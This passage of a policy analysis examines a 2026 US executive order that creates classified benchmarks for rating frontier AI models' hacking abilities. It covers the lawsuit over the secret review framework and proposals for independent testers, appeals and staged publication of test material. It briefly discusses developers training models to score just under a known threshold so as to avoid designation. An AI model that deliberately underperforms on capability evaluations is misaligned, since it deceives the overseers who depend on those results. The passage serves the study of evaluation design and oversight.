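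The US government has taken almost the opposite approach for the most advanced AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires a classified benchmarking process to assess how well AI models perform tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

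| Question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Who builds the benchmarks? | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in consultation with others, including NIST |
| Who decides? | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| What does a developer do with a covered model? | It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners |
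| Does a developer have to take part? | No, and the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance |
| Can a developer appeal? | The order provides no appeal and creates no enforceable rights |

The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA's director decides. The three agencies are to build the process and "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase could mean the threshold itself, the decision on each model, or both. The order also doesn't specify when a decision is due, when a designation ends, or how long trusted partners should have a model before the public gets it.

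A developer can legally ignore the arrangement, but it may not feel free to. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing over the framework, so it is not a neutral source.

The security case for classifying test items is strong. An item might require a model to exploit a flaw that the software's maker hasn't yet fixed, and anyone who obtained the item could try the same attack. Keeping the threshold secret is also useful, because a developer that wants to avoid designation can't train a model to score just below a threshold it doesn't know. A published threshold could also show foreign governments which capabilities US officials fear most.

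Lazear's argument applies only partly here. In his example, drivers need to know the speed limit because they are supposed to obey it, but the order doesn't ask developers to make their models worse at hacking. Developers still have an interest in correct and consistent decisions. If the benchmark wrongly put one company's model above the line and left a rival's equally capable model below it, neither company could discover the error from published information.

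### Separating the tester from the judge

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu's main objection is that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Wrongly designating a harmless model would delay it and waste officials' time, and missing a dangerous one would let it reach the public without the planned precautions. Developers may also decline to join a voluntary scheme if they can't check that it treats everyone alike.

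Liu would give the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do classified work, and the companies whose models they would test don't fund them.

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns it to a centre, and the developer gives that centre access.
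3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report that rates the model against each standard as "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold", and explains the methods and their limitations.
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for roughly 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. On those figures, each evaluation after the first year would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million. The estimate is rough, because the centres don't publish how much staff time they have.

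The proposal resembles FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors test a service and write a report, and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so companies and researchers can also criticize the standard itself. Liu's research centres would apply benchmarks that only people with clearance could read. The centres might catch a badly run test, but they would have less reason to challenge a threshold set too high or too low.

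The centres are also more independent of developers than of the government. Agencies with a role in the order sponsor all four centres that Liu names, and Liu concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated. Even so, a written report by another organization would make it harder for the NSA's director to ignore an inconvenient result and give a later investigator something to examine.

Liu rejected CAISI, the federal AI testing centre within NIST, because it has a small budget and is not a national security agency. CAISI has shared information about models' capabilities with the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported a directive curbing its work in June 2026, which reduced this source of public information. The government ordered a classified source of information about AI models the same month.

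Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, at a one-off cost of about $2.5 million. Early access lets a partner find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers have the same tool. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America. A hospital or a small utility could use published criteria to see whether it qualified, and the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark's items.

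### The lawsuit over the framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 1 August 2026. Three days later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would give the details only to companies taking part in the process. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says that officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

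This kind of partial disclosure gives the public little protection and may distort competition. The companies at the preview could start preparing at once, while their rivals didn't know what to prepare for. A buyer or regulator should give every supplier the same information on the same day, however little that is.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of those taking part and the legal basis. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records are useful for only a matter of weeks, because new models are already going through the review. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out.

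In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list.

| Records withheld | Pages | Government's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation |
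| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

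The security argument is much stronger for some of this material than for the rest. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest spies. The framework may contain sensitive passages too, but the government claims it can't separate out any part of the seven pages for release. A court might accept that claim, since judges often defer to officials on national security. But withholding all seven pages is hard to defend as policy, because a description of how long a review takes and who can correct a mistake would not help anyone attack a computer.

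The NSA could also publish how many models it had tested and designated, how long decisions took, and how often a second run of the same model gave a different result. These figures would not reveal any test item or the threshold. If one model in five changed category on a second run, developers and Congress would know that the benchmark needed improvement.

### Appeals against a hidden test

A supplier that fails a hidden test can't check the items itself, so the ministry's contract should let an independent reviewer see the items, the product's answers and the grader's decisions. The supplier should be able to appeal on specific grounds.

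- The grader marked harmless answers as harmful.
- The laboratory tested the wrong version or used the wrong settings.
- A technical fault cut answers short, as happened to DeepSeek-R1 in Hobbhahn and colleagues' study.
- Some items fell outside the published specification.
- The ministry treated another supplier more leniently.

Bad luck should not be on the list of grounds for an immediate retest. A good product will sometimes fail by chance, but it can enter the next round. If suppliers could demand a retest by claiming bad luck, every supplier with a bad product could demand one too.

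Appeals have the same bias as banks' comments on the Fed's models, since no supplier will appeal against a pass. Suppose a grader flags 12 of a chatbot's 500 answers as harmful, and the limit is 10. On appeal, the reviewer finds that three of the 12 were wrongly flagged, which leaves nine, so the product passes. But the grader may also have missed three harmful answers among the other 488, which would bring the total back to 12. The reviewer should therefore regrade all 500 answers. At three minutes each, that takes 25 hours, a small burden compared with the harm of approving an unsafe product.

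Because the ministry retires test items after each round, it can usually show a supplier the items its product failed. It should do so only after every supplier has taken the test. It should withhold any item that would teach a reader something dangerous, and let the reviewer describe the fault in general terms instead. Reusing items would save money, but the ministry could not then disclose them so openly, which would weaken appeals.

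For a classified benchmark, the reviewer would need a security clearance and should work for an organization other than the NSA. The review would also need to be fast, because the government's access lasts up to 30 days and a two-month review would come too late to help the developer. Liu's "undetermined" rating could automatically trigger a second test before anyone had to appeal.

### What to publish, and when

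The ministry can publish most of its test without helping suppliers game it, if it releases each part at the right time. The table assumes a rotating test in which each item counts toward a score only once.

| Part of the test | When to publish it | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Before inviting bids, to every supplier at once | Which modules a round will include, until suppliers have handed in their products |
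| Sample items | With the specification | Any item that may count in a later round |
| Scoring method | With the specification, including the grading rules and the pass mark | The automated grader itself |
| Error rates | Before the first round, with an update after each one | Nothing, since the rates don't reveal any items |
| Retired items | After every supplier has taken the test and appeals have closed | Anchor items still in use, and items that contain dangerous information |
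| Individual results | To the supplier straight away, and to the public once appeals have closed | Details of a weakness that people could exploit, until the supplier has had time to fix it |
| Grounds for appeal | In the contract, with a deadline for each step | Other suppliers' confidential answers, which only the reviewer should see |
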